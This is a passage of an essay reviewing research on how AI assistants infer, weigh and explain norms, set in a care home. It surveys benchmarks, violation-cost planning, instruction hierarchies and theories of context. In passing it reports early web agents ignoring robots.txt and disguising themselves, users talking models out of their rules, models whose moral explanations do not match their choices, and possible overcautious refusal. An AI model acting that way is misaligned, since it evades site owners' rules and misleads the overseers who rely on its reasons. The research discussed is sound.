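Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. The human figures cover half the norms and are based on the best of about four attempts at each. They show that people can solve the task, but they overstate how well an average person does.

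GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its success when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering it. The models' guesses about the norms improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then stopped improving while still far from correct, even though the models kept breaking norms and receiving penalties.

Li and colleagues also found that the models' guesses improved most after their own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody may go within six squares of a character from another group. Other characters then made 173 such moves without a penalty. The first of these was enough to refute the rule, because every violation in NormGym draws a penalty, but the model kept the rule for 56 steps, until it was penalized itself.

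Trial and error is a bad way to learn norms in a care home. Malle and colleagues warn against letting agents experiment on people to find out what is appropriate, and some mistakes can't be undone. If the assistant learns not to tell the daughter about the pill only after telling her, the resident has already been harmed. Most of the human participants reported learning either by watching others or about equally from others' violations and their own.

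The design of the test may explain part of the difference. The newcomer's own penalties were described in its prompt and recorded in its memory, while other characters' penalties appeared only as marks in the picture. A model with an equally good record of other characters' penalties might have learned more from them.

Even successful models inferred too many rules. When the researchers split the final guesses into separate rules, 43% of Claude Opus 5's rules were neither stated nor implied by the real norm. In one case it correctly worked out how the queue should bend, but added an exit route and several no-go areas. Such additions may do no harm in a test that penalises only violations, but an assistant that invented no-go areas in the care home would be less useful, and nobody would know why.

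Training helped only slightly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other characters' actions were permitted worked best, raising its success rate from zero to 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). Even then, it learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might have gained more.

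### Reading the Room

*Reading the Room* (October 2026) studies hidden norms about how agents write. Wynn and colleagues had a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, answer difficult exam questions in debate with two other agents. The other agents shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's message followed a norm it hadn't been told about. Otherwise they replied "No response." The 48 norms included using a lightning-bolt emoji, opening with "Great question!" and writing the invented word "plok" in place of "therefore". The newcomer's answers improved when it could see the others' reasoning, so it had an incentive to learn the norm.

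With only a memory of its last ten debates, the newcomer rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, also largely failed with memory alone, so the newcomer's small size can't fully explain the failure. The researchers then tried four kinds of "normative module", a separate component that revised each message before the newcomer sent it.

| Module | How it revises the newcomer's message |
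|---|---|
| Direct edit | Makes it resemble the other agents' messages, without stating a rule |
| Infer and edit | States the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Theory of mind | Tracks what each agent seems to believe and expect, and derives a rule from that |
| Contrastive | Compares messages that follow the norm with messages that met a refusal |

All four methods helped. Direct editing did best on average, with about 61% of messages following the norm. When the module inferred a rule first, it succeeded 63% of the time on Gemma 4 31B and 6% on the smaller Qwen3 8B.

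Some of these failures have little to do with understanding a community. The modules scored 61% on norms that called for inserting a symbol or fixed phrase, but 17% on those that required an exact count, such as using a word twice. With one combination of module and model, messages began with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the norm required it, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when the norm required that instead. The two norms are equally easy to understand, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps how readily the model produces each word.

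More worryingly, the modules also copied quirks that the community didn't enforce, such as always including a star, which Wynn and colleagues had given to individual agents. The modules that followed the norm best also copied these quirks most. In one case the real norm was to include the lightning bolt, but the inferred rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Modules that took refusals into account copied the quirks somewhat less.

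Children copy pointless actions too, often because they take them for norms, but they become more selective when copying has drawbacks. To test whether the models would also become more selective, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The modules kept copying. Performance fell steeply for nearly all of them, and with Gemma 4 31B both accuracy and norm-following dropped by more than half. Copying may not explain the whole drop, since the sonnets would also have made the norm harder to spot.

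Copying everything is a reasonable policy when copying is easy and exclusion has serious consequences. An assistant that copies all of a nurse's habits does little harm by humming on its rounds, but a great deal by chatting about residents in the corridor.

Stronger models may be better at telling norms from irrelevant habits. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored 100% on six norms and never mistook the habit itself for the norm. It did worse on the other two, and in one of them it interpreted the pauses as a custom of queueing and giving way. This was an easy version of the problem because it included only norms the model had already learned perfectly.

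Both studies simplify communities a good deal. The norms never change, every violation brings an immediate response, and nobody disagrees about the rules. In a care home, a mistake might instead lead to a complaint to the manager a week later.

### Telling agents the rules

GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it knew the norm, which suggests that communities could instead state their rules. This may help people too. *Punish and Voice*, which combines a laboratory game with simulations, found that punishment promotes cooperation better when the punisher also states the norm.

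Many websites have already tried something similar with a file called robots.txt, which states which pages automated visitors may use. Compliance is voluntary, but most of these visitors complied. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe how the arrangement broke down when early AI agents ignored the files and disguised themselves. Websites responded by treating all automated traffic as hostile, and some now block agents or degrade their service without saying so. An agent treated this way is worse off than the newcomer in the debate, because it may not realise it has been sanctioned.

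Pattison and colleagues propose that platforms disclose what they allow agents to do, what they block and why. In return, agents would identify themselves and the person or organisation that authorised them. On sites that allow anonymous use, an agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it.

A published rule would still need to be justified. Someone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead, and any restriction should address a concrete risk in the least restrictive way. A support group could still keep agents out to remain a place for people, but a platform couldn't exclude them just to protect its own competing product. Platforms have some legitimate complaints, though. Some told the researchers that an agent can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person when answering a single question.

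Published rules suit the web better than they suit a care home. A website's owner decides its rules, but nobody decided that the window chair was reserved, and the staff may not think of it as a rule. Such customs are also numerous and change quickly, so any list will be incomplete. Stating a rule also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it, since the models in NormAct often broke even a specific rule they had been given.

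Malle and colleagues recommend that designers give the agent a set of basic norms, which the agent then adds to by observing, receiving instruction and asking for advice. The agent will have many teachers, but some will teach it badly and some may mislead it on purpose.

The assistant could also publish a list of the norms it has learned. The list might include "window chair reserved, probability 0.97, based on ten people passing and one rebuke" and "garden door stays shut, never seen open". The staff could confirm the first, delete the second, and add any norms the assistant had missed. Residents could object to any custom they thought the home should drop.

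## Choosing an action when roles, norms and values conflict

Suppose the staff have corrected every error in the assistant's list of customs. Under these customs, staff tell the incoming nurse about missed doses and keep residents' confidences. The assistant can't follow both customs on the evening of the skipped pill.

### Three kinds of conflict

Two norms conflict when an agent ought to follow each of them and can't follow both. Some of these conflicts only look like dilemmas. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) point out that people often add exceptions to their norms or change their minds, so norms that were once compatible can later conflict. They propose a logic in which one norm can defeat another, and prove that it resolves such conflicts. If the manager said in spring that every missed dose belongs in the report, and in autumn that missed vitamins don't, the assistant can leave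 out the vitamins without weighing the two instructions, because the second is an exception to the first, like an "unless" clause in a SLEEC rule.

Roles can conflict even when each makes sense by itself. The assistant listens to the resident's worries as her companion, but it also passes some of them on for the nurse's report. An exception for one pill wouldn't solve this, because the conflict would return when she mentions a fall or an extra glass of sherry. The home could use a separate program for companionship that contributes nothing to the report, or it could at least tell residents which role comes first.

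A norm can also conflict with a value. Even in a home with no custom of keeping confidences, reporting the pill would override the resident's wishes and so go against her autonomy. The assistant may later find grounds to criticise the norm by scoring its outcomes, but it has to decide now what to tell the nurse, who is waiting for her report.

The importance of a value can change with the context. Murukannaiah and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who is visually impaired and puts safety before privacy when he travels, so his software agent photographs his surroundings and shares the pictures with his friends. When a trusted friend travels with him, the agent does not need to give up his privacy. An agent that stored a single ranking of Charlie's values would act wrongly on one of these trips.

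### Planning with violation costs

When a conflict is real, the agent needs a way to choose. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, let an agent suspend a norm for a while at a cost. They write each norm as a statement about a sequence of events, using linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "at some point" and "until" to ordinary logic. "Don't talk to people who are talking", for example, becomes a requirement to stay silent until the other person stops. Each norm also has a weight that represents its importance. The method then works as follows:

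1. A program turns each norm into a small automaton, which reads events one at a time and tracks whether the agent is complying.
2. At every time step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and decides, for each norm, whether to keep it or suspend it.
3. Suspending a norm pauses its automaton, so that the step doesn't count as a failure, but adds the norm's weight to the total cost.
4. A planner that knows how likely each action is to lead to each outcome looks for the course of action with the lowest expected total.

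Later violations count for slightly less. If an agent suspends a norm of weight w for the next n steps, the cost is

w × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number just below 1. Breaking an important norm therefore costs more than breaking a minor one, and a long violation costs more than a short one. The agent pursues its task only with the actions that this calculation leaves open. In NormAct, by contrast, models that knew the specific rule often failed to reconcile it with their goal.

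Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method, with γ = 0.99, on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. Its norms were to keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not to interrupt people who are talking (5), not to get damaged (200) and not to let humans get injured (40,000).

| Situation | Cheapest option | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries up in three steps | Wait: 2.97 | Vacuum it: 200 |
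| Broken glass, and the robot can't warn anyone | Vacuum it and get damaged: 200 | Ignore it for a single step: at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, and the robot can warn a human who is on the phone | Interrupt the call and leave the glass: 103.96 | Vacuum it: 200 |

In a fourth scenario, the robot had only the cleaning norm, which it couldn't fully satisfy because a human kept making messes. It still sometimes stopped cleaning to recharge, because a flat battery would have permanently prevented it from cleaning.

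These choices look sensible except in the last row of the table, where discounting leads the robot to leave broken glass on the floor forever. The total penalty for a floor that stays dirty forever is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, which is less than the 200 for damage. With γ = 0.999 it would be 1,000, and the robot would do better to vacuum up the glass. Discounting has a worse effect on distant harms. The penalty for an injury 1,000 steps away would be only about 1.7, less than the penalty for waiting until the puddle dries. Kasenberg and Scheutz use discounting to keep the totals finite, and acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less. One alternative, averaging the penalty per step over an endless future, would ignore every violation that eventually ends.

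The method also slows down rapidly as norms are added. With 20 norms, the agent must consider at each step 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of norms to keep or suspend. Recognising the context first would help by limiting the planner to the norms that apply there. The planner also needs a complete model of how the world responds to its actions, which nobody has for a care home.

Someone also has to supply the weights. Malle and colleagues suggest using normative demand, but its 0-to-1 scale can't be used directly for the weights. In the illustrative conversion of Malle's ratings, "required" is 0.47 above the neutral point of 0.5, and "suggested" is 0.22 above it. If these distances were the weights, breaking three suggestions would count as worse than breaking one requirement. By comparison, the vacuum robot's largest weight is 40,000 times its smallest.

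People don't usually state weights when they give instructions, either. Williams, Briggs and colleagues open a paper on how robots should refuse commands with a scene from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround". A robot malfunctions after a man orders it to fetch selenium, and he realises he gave the order without urgency because he considered it routine.

### What the skipped pill costs

Illustrative weights show how the method applies to the skipped pill. Suppose the pill is a heart medicine and the night shift lasts eight hours. The home's norm is that the night nurse should always know about a missed dose, and each hour she doesn't know carries a penalty of 1. Telling her against the resident's wishes carries a penalty of 2. Doing so without the resident's knowledge adds another 3, because the resident would go on believing that her secret was safe.

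| Option | Nurse doesn't know | Disclosure | Going behind her back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing all night | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Tell the nurse secretly | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tell the resident first, then the nurse within an hour | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The assistant should tell the resident that it has to report the pill, and then report it. This result doesn't depend much on the exact weights. The penalty for disclosure would have to rise from 2 to more than 7 before silence had the lowest penalty.

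Now suppose that the pill is a vitamin, and breaking the reporting norm for the whole night carries a penalty of 2 instead of 8. Silence is now the best choice, with a penalty of 2. Telling the resident first is narrowly worse at 2.25, which includes 0.25 for an hour's delay, and telling the nurse secretly still has a penalty of 5.

If the assistant doesn't know which pill she skipped, it can choose the action with the lowest expected loss. That action is staying silent only if the probability that she skipped her heart medicine is below about 5%. The assistant should therefore look the pill up before deciding, and if it can't find out, it should treat the pill as important.

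A planner can only compare the options on its list, and this list lacks a way to leave out the vitamin without misleading the night nurse, who expects the report to mention every missed pill. The home could add one by starting every report with a standard sentence, such as "This report covers missed doses of critical medicines only."

### Weights or a fixed order

In a weighted sum, enough small penalties can outweigh any large one. Without discounting, the vacuum robot would let a person be injured to avoid being damaged 201 times. In the care home, suppose that refusing to answer the daughter carries a penalty of 0.5 per call and telling her about the pill carries a penalty of 7. A planner that expected more than 14 calls would tell her on the first one, overriding her mother's right to decide who knows about her medicines because the daughter was likely to keep calling.

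A strict order of priority prevents such trades. The agent compares its options on the most important norm, and considers the next norm only if the options are equally good on the first. But the agent then ignores how much is at stake. If the home put health first and privacy second, the assistant would report the vitamin even if doing so benefited health only slightly and the resident minded a great deal.

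Some developers of language models use an order of priority to decide whose instructions prevail. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, explains the structure of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Every policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with higher authority. Users and developers cannot override a fairly small set of hard rules, most of them prohibitions, but a larger set of defaults can be overridden. For example, a model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, but a user's request for a humorous roast generally takes priority over a default policy against abuse.

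The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* says it has these levels because the company's general goals are too broad to determine what a model should do when those goals conflict. Under the spec, the model should obey developers and users except in specified categories of harmful requests, where it should refuse or give only a safe answer. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the hierarchy as root, system, developer and user, and links to the December 2025 version of the Model Spec.

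This order would settle some conflicts in the care home. If the manager's instructions had developer status, a resident couldn't cancel the duty to report by asking the assistant to ignore it. But the resident, the nurse and the daughter would all be users. The order doesn't determine which of them should prevail, so the manager would have to write that into the instructions.

It seems better to divide authority between the nurse and the resident by subject. The nurse could decide what the handover report covers, and the resident could decide what her family learns. Ranking the nurse above the resident on everything would be a mistake, because the nurse could then order the assistant to tell the daughter about the pill. The daughter is not one of the assistant's principals (the people and organisations it acts for), so she can ask it questions but not give it orders. It should still take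 her interests into account.

Fixed orders of priority also fail in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the manager tells the assistant to contact the night nurse only through the evening report, so that she isn't constantly interrupted. At three in the morning, a resident says she has chest pain and asks for help. If the manager's instructions always outrank residents' requests, the assistant should wait until the next evening report to tell the nurse. OpenAI's reference to the spirit of an instruction would probably prevent this, since no manager could have meant the instruction to cover chest pain. But working out that spirit takes judgement, and fixed orders are largely meant to reduce the need for judgement.

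The two methods can be combined. Kasenberg and Scheutz's theory ranks norms by priority and uses weights only to decide between norms of equal rank, although their vacuum robot uses weights alone. The home could adopt two absolute rules: never tell relatives about a resident's medicines without her consent, and never give the nurse a false report. The planner would discard any option that breaks either rule and weigh the rest.

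Both rules are prohibitions, and an agent can usually obey several prohibitions at once by holding back. Here, this works as long as the report's opening sentence keeps an omission from counting as a denial. If the absolute rules were "always report missed doses" and "always keep a resident's confidences", the assistant would face the original dilemma again, without weights to resolve it.

### Asking and refusing

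An agent often has better options than obeying one norm and breaking another, such as asking the resident for permission. Murukannaiah and colleagues stress that consent can legitimize an action that would otherwise infringe someone's autonomy. They also describe two views of consent, one as a choice in the person's mind and the other as an act of communication that gives someone else a power. The difference matters if the resident sighs and says, "Tell her if you must." She has communicated permission but may not have chosen freely, so the assistant should make clear that for a vitamin she can still say no.

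However, asking a question can reveal information. If the assistant asks the nurse, "Should I tell you when a resident skips a pill and wants it kept quiet?", it has more or less told her that a resident has done so. The assistant should ask the manager general questions like this before such a situation arises.

The assistant can also refuse the resident's request for secrecy or the daughter's request for news, but it then has to decide what reason to give. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied requests that were both wrong and difficult for a robot to carry out, which gave it two reasons to refuse. The requests ranged from pushing an empty cup onto a woman to throwing hot coffee at her. Participants chose the reply they preferred, and the results suggest that a robot should consistently include the moral reason.

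A robot that mentions only its weak arms seems to imply that it would throw the coffee if it were stronger. Similarly, if the assistant told the daughter that it had no access to the medicines record, she might reasonably ask the manager to give it access. Hanson and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a robot can become less likeable if the politeness of its refusal doesn't match the seriousness of the request. A worried daughter therefore deserves a gentler refusal than someone who asks a robot to throw coffee at Gabbie.

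### Explaining a refusal by a norm or by a role

An agent can justify a refusal with a norm ("that would be cheating") or with its role ("a good teacher wouldn't do that"). Researchers at the Colorado School of Mines compared these two kinds of justification in several experiments. The idea of appealing to roles came from Confucian role ethics, which holds that people's duties come from their roles in relationships, and that people become better by reflecting on those roles and living up to them.

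In *Towards A Role Ethics Approach to Command Rejection*, Wen, Jackson and colleagues showed 128 people in the United States videos in which someone asks a robot instructor to help with cheating. Each participant saw one of six replies. The robot asked a question, refused or rebuked the person, and it appealed either to the norm against cheating or to what a good instructor would do. The researchers expected the appeal to a role to make people reflect more, because viewers would have to work out for themselves why a good instructor wouldn't help.

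They found the opposite. Both kinds of reply increased mindfulness, measured by a questionnaire on how attentive and aware people felt, but appeals to a norm increased it more. The two kinds of reply were about equally good at promoting trust and at convincing people that the robot shouldn't comply. People rated the robot as better at its job when it appealed to its role, but the experiment had no control group to compare this with.

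Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary and suggest that Americans may be more used to moral rules than to role ethics. Another possible explanation is that people responded to the accusation rather than to the type of reason, since the replies based on a norm used the word "cheating", while those based on a role referred only to "that".

A later experiment was more useful because it also varied the robot's role. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend* (2022), Wen, Han and Williams used a program that stored each norm with its context, the relationship it applies to, and whether it forbids, permits or requires the action. The program could produce four kinds of refusal from the same record. When a student asked for an answer during an exam, for instance, the robot could say only that it couldn't give the answer, or it could add that the student was taking an exam, that a good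 teacher doesn't give students answers, or both. Each of 120 participants watched four videos, each with a different role and a different kind of refusal.

| Robot's role | Request it refuses | Reason that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell Riley, its supervisor, to take out the rubbish | Role |
| Teacher | Give a student an exam answer | Context |
| Teammate | Fetch a toolbox that Sam is using | Role and context about equally good |
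| Friend | Hide a meeting from Alex | Little difference |

Overall, people trusted the robot more, found it more intelligent and felt they understood it better when it gave any reason than when it gave none. Which reason worked better depended on the situation, and in some cases the evidence for this was strong. For the subordinate, the role explanation scored higher on reliability than the context explanation, and the ratings were about 205 times more probable if the two explanations differed in effect than if they didn't. For the teacher, the context explanation scored higher, and the ratio was about 33.

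People had no objection when the robot teacher mentioned its role and the exam together, which suggests that they don't simply dislike robots that claim authority over them. Wen and colleagues think people's reactions depended on whether the reason explained the refusal. "Riley is my supervisor" explains why a robot can't ask Riley to take out the rubbish, but "I'm in the workplace" doesn't. "A good teacher wouldn't" leaves out the exam, and could suggest that it would be fine for someone who wasn't a teacher to hand over the answers. A robot that gives a badly chosen reason can therefore seem to approve of something wrong. For example, a robot that refuses to steal something because it would make noise during quiet hours implies that stealing is fine at other times.

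Each role appeared with only one request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being a subordinate from the effect of being asked about the rubbish. The participants also didn't know the relationships in advance, whereas people in a care home know who the nurse is. Still, the explanation that combined role and context never did clearly worse than either reason alone, so it is a reasonable default.

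A third study, *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies* by Wen, Kim and colleagues, tested reminders instead of refusals. Across four experiments, 316 online workers counted the words "a", "an" and "the" in two old texts. Between the texts, a robot in a video reminded some workers that accepting payment obliged them to provide good data. It told others that a good paid participant helps researchers by providing good data, and gave the rest no reminder.

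The reminders mostly made no difference. Of 16 comparisons across the four experiments, only two favoured a reminder, and both times it was the one about the role. In one experiment it improved accuracy, but only when the questionnaire about doing paid work well came before the second text. In another it improved people's attitude to careful work when the second text came before the questionnaire. The researchers suggest that appeals to a role take effect only if people have a chance to reflect or practise. They also acknowledge that some of their findings may be false positives, which is quite likely with so many comparisons.

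For the care home, these experiments support having the assistant give the actual reason for its decision. It could tell the daughter, "I'm your mother's assistant, and I don't discuss residents' medicines unless they've agreed." This states its role and the norm, and lets her know that her mother's agreement would change the answer. None of the experiments shows that people behave better over time when a robot appeals to roles.

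### The whole evening

When the resident asks for secrecy, the assistant makes no promise and tells her that it has to report missed doses of critical medicines. It then looks up the pill and asks why she skipped it. Her answer may be useful in itself, for example if the pill makes her dizzy.

If the pill is a vitamin, the assistant tells her it will keep the matter to itself. The evening report opens with its usual sentence about critical medicines and doesn't mention the vitamin. If the nurse asks directly whether everybody took all their pills, the assistant can't say yes. It can reply that it reports only on critical medicines, and it should give that reply every night, whether or not anyone has skipped a vitamin.

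If the pill is the heart medicine, the assistant tells the resident that the nurse has to know, and offers her the chance to tell the nurse herself. If the nurse asks for the report in the meantime, the assistant says that one item will follow within the hour. If the resident hasn't told the nurse by then, the assistant reports the missed dose. It gives the reason only if the resident agrees or the nurse needs it to treat her.

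The daughter's call involves less conflict, since no norm requires the assistant to tell her anything about medicines. It declines to discuss them and offers to put her through to her mother. It must do this even on evenings when her mother has taken all her pills. If it usually said "She's had all her pills" and refused to answer only tonight, the daughter would know from the refusal that something was wrong.

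The assistant may still get something wrong. Suppose it discovers at midnight that the home's list was out of date, and that the pill it thought was a vitamin was a new heart medicine. It should call the nurse at once, tell her which dose the resident missed and explain that the list was wrong. Hanson and colleagues cite evidence that robots regain more trust by explaining a failure than by denying it or only apologising. The assistant should also explain the call to the resident, because it had told her that it would keep the matter to itself.

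## Why it is hard to make the combination natural

The plan for the whole evening keeps the assistant honest, but it has the assistant say the same sentences every night, whether or not anyone has skipped a pill, which would sound odd in the lounge. An experienced nurse would be more likely to make a joke or change the subject. Designers want agents to have this ease too, and they usually call it being natural.

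### What "natural" can mean

A design is natural to specify if people can write down its norms much as they would explain them to a new colleague. The pill rule comes fairly close because a nurse can read it, but somebody had to foresee its exceptions.

For the people who deal with an agent, "natural" usually means fluent. Watkins and colleagues interviewed engineers in an industrial research laboratory who were building systems to collaborate with people. The engineers called an interaction unnatural if it annoyed or burdened the user. They wanted turn-taking to be smooth and the system not to interrupt people's work. Earlier interface research had used "natural" more for gestures, facial expressions and touch.

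An agent can also be natural in the sense that it is as flexible as a person when somebody does something unexpected.

These aims can conflict. Watkins and colleagues point out that interrupting and then repairing the conversation is a crucial part of how people interact, so a system that never interrupts is fluent but not much like a person. The engineers also expected people to instruct a system just by working in front of it, but never described a system that communicated through its own work. A nurse can see from the state of a colleague's trolley that the medication round is nearly over. The assistant has nothing similar for her to see, so it has to interrupt her to report its progress.

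### Can context be stored at all?

The most fundamental objection to the methods described so far is that they treat context as existing before anybody acts. The objection goes back to *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a thesis published by Xerox that contrasts two views of action. On the first view, which Suchman attributes to cognitive science, a plan precedes an action and prescribes it at any level of detail. People then understand each other by recognising each other's plans, using shared conventions and knowledge of typical situations. On the second view, from social science, people act in particular circumstances and their plans derive from that activity. A lecture note by Svein (2023), *planer og situert handling*, quotes Suchman's 1987 book, where Suchman writes that a plan no more controls what people do than a map controls where a traveller goes.

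*What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (Dourish, 2004) extended this criticism to devices that sense their surroundings. Designers of these devices typically defined context as the location, the time, and the identity of nearby people and objects. Dourish rejected the four assumptions he found behind such definitions.

| Assumption | Dourish's alternative | In the lounge (invented) |
|---|---|---|
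| Context is information that a system can record | Things are context only in relation to some activity | The open door matters to a confession but not to a chat about the weather |
| Designers can list the relevant features in advance | People settle what is relevant as they go along | Nobody listed the television, but the resident turns it up so that others can't hear her |
| The same features matter every time | Relevance belongs to one occasion | The nurse's coat matters tonight because she has stayed on after her shift |
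| Context surrounds an activity and is separate from it | The activity produces its own context | The talk becomes private when the resident lowers her voice and the assistant lowers its volume |

In one of Dourish's examples, two people are talking and one remarks that the place is too public. Their location, until then in the background, becomes the topic of conversation. In another example, from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, someone mentions seeing an accident on the way to the bank. The listener takes the accident as worth reporting and the trip as ordinary. The speaker presents the trip as ordinary by not explaining it, and the listener accepts this by not asking about it.

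What people notice also depends on their skills. An apprentice shoemaker sees differences in the size, shape and colour of pieces of leather, whereas a skilled shoemaker sees how durable and workable each one is. A designer who asked the care home's staff which features matter would therefore get different lists from a trainee and a nurse with twenty years' experience.

Dourish applies the same argument to rules. On this view, people come to share a rule by choosing to follow it and showing each other that they do, rather than following it because they already share it.

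This creates a problem for the assistant's estimate of a 0.77 probability of a handover. Bayes' rule assumes that one of the listed contexts already holds and that the agent only has to find out which. But suppose the nurse comes in without having decided whether to take the report or chat, and will go along with whatever the assistant begins. Then none of the contexts holds yet, and the assistant would make the situation a handover by starting its report.

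### What partial models can still do

The objection shows that no stored description of context can be complete, but an incomplete one may still be useful, just as a map helps travellers without determining their route. The medication round runs in roughly the same way every evening, and the nurses rely on that. A social practice with a few landmarks leaves the steps between them open, so it allows for some of the improvisation that Suchman and Dourish describe.

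Dourish asks how a system can help people work out the context between them. One suggestion is that systems should display their own context. For example, people using a laptop in a café want to know whether the connection is secure enough for what they are about to do. No designer can answer that in advance, but the system can show how it is connected and let people judge. An assistant that announces the handover does much the same, and lets a nurse who only came for a chat say so. Dourish also wants people to be able to change how a system works at a deeper level than its menus and shortcuts.

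A partial model is therefore good enough if somebody notices its mistakes and can repair them. In the lounge, both conditions can fail. The resident may not realise that the assistant has stopped treating the conversation as private, and nobody can make the daughter forget about the pill once she knows. The assistant can guess whether the nurse wants to chat, because a wrong guess causes only a moment's awkwardness, but it needs firmer rules for disclosures.

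### An explicit norm layer

Designers can put those rules in a separate layer that the agent consults before it acts. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems* (De Vos, Fornara and colleagues) reports on a 2025 seminar about this approach. It defines a policy as an explicit, machine-readable representation that guides an autonomous party's decisions. The approach's attractions are transparency and good explanations. When the assistant declines to tell the daughter something, anyone with access can look up the rule it applied.

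This design fails when the written policy differs from what people meant by it. De Vos and colleagues note that an agent may deviate from the policy for a good reason, because the computer's version left out something that the informal policy allowed. Healthcare systems handle such cases by "breaking the glass", which means that staff can override the lock on a record in an emergency and the system logs that they did. The care home could similarly let the assistant break its rules, as long as it notifies the manager each time. But the assistant would then need to judge what counts as an emergency, and it can't make that judgement from a layer of rules alone.

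Some norms are also hard to write down. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) calls a norm implicit if a community can't state it precisely but still agrees on what follows it and what breaks it. How close to stand to someone is an example. A designer could set a robot's distance at 80 centimetres, but the robot would then stand that far from a colleague, a stranger and someone who is crying, even though the right distance can differ for each.

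### Conduct learned by a language model

A language model picks up many such norms from text without anyone stating them. The theory of appropriateness, first published in 2024, explains why this might work. It proposes that people do something similar, acting by completing the pattern "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" Leibo and colleagues developed this account of human decisions in a separate paper in 2026.

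The formal model treats a person as an actor playing that person. The actor puts what it observes into words and adds relevant memories. It may also add answers to questions that it asks itself, such as how long it is until dinner. A network that works like a language model then continues the text, and the continuation is the action:

a ~ p( · | o, z₁, …, z_K)

Here o is the observation, z₁ to z_K are the memories and answers, p is the network's probability for each continuation, and ~ means the action a is drawn from those probabilities. Afterwards the whole episode goes into memory.

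Suppose Alice sees an apple and a banana, and remembers that she is hungry and likes apples. She will probably eat the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. If the banana were a plate instead, Alice would need no memory that plates are inedible, because the network has already learned that. The network learns implicit norms in the same way, while an explicit rule, such as a ban on apples, can be stored in memory until something prompts its recall.

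In theories of rational choice, by contrast, a person lists the options, predicts the consequences of each and picks the one with the highest expected value, much as the planner did with the skipped pill. Leibo and colleagues treat this procedure as another learned pattern, which people use where it is appropriate. Their theory doesn't need fixed preferences, since a person's tastes can develop through experience and the company they keep.

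An agent built this way could be natural in all three senses. The 2024 paper discusses a problem that safety researchers posed in 2016: how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone. A designer can now simply tell a robot that runs on a language model to behave as a human janitor would. According to the paper, failures look more like forgetting one's role, as happens when a user talks a model out of its rules. The Claude models that mistook the real internet for a simulation failed differently, because they kept to the role they had been given but were wrong about the situation.

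### What is wrong with doing what people do?

The main criticism of the theory is moral. *Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares society to a patchwork quilt of communities that live together without agreeing on values. One reader commented that some practices are simply atrocities, and that people should push back against a community that considers them part of its culture rather than compromise with it.

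The essay rejects the view that "anything goes". For instance, it treats the condemnation of war crimes as a principle that people defend because it makes coexistence possible, rather than as a timeless truth. But it also argues that people inside a culture can't reliably tell its important rules from its silly ones, because they punish violations of both in the same way. An agent that completes its community's patterns would have the same problem. The 2024 paper acknowledges that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour.

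This criticism seems right for artificial agents, even if the theory describes people well. An assistant that only completed the staff's pattern would tell the daughter about the pill, so an assistant also needs a separate standard, such as the home's goal for autonomy.

The implicit design is also hard to inspect, because the reasons a model gives may not match its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) analysed the moral explanations of 13 models on a scale of moral development. The explanations clustered in the two highest stages, while most human adults reason at the stage below. Some models gave high-level justifications for choices that belonged to a lower stage. All 13 models were also far more consistent across dilemmas than people are, which is also unnatural. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) uses the term "facsimile problem" for the worry behind such tests, which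 is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

Leibo and colleagues point out that people are often bad at explaining their judgements too. But the home can show a nurse her mistake and expect her to respond to it. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* argues that the ability to respond in this way matters more for accountability than a perfect record, since anyone can break a norm by mistake.

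When a model behaves badly, designers usually add another sentence to its instructions. Edelman and colleagues warn that the effects are hard to predict, because knowing how a system behaves under two principles doesn't reveal how it will behave under three. If it recommends something harmful, the designer can't easily tell whether it misread "helpful", "safe" or the relation between them. Adding "but be safe" might make it refuse to discuss medicine at all. Letting the model ask for clarification only postpones the problem, they argue, because it still has no criterion for an adequate answer.

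### A language model with a norm module

In a mixed design, the language model handles perception and conversation, while a separate module stores the critical norms and checks each action before the model takes it. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, such modules helped a newcomer follow hidden norms but also copied irrelevant quirks.

| | Explicit norm layer | Language model alone | Language model with norm module |
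|---|---|---|---|
| To specify | Write down every context and norm | Describe the role | Write the critical norms and connect them to the model |
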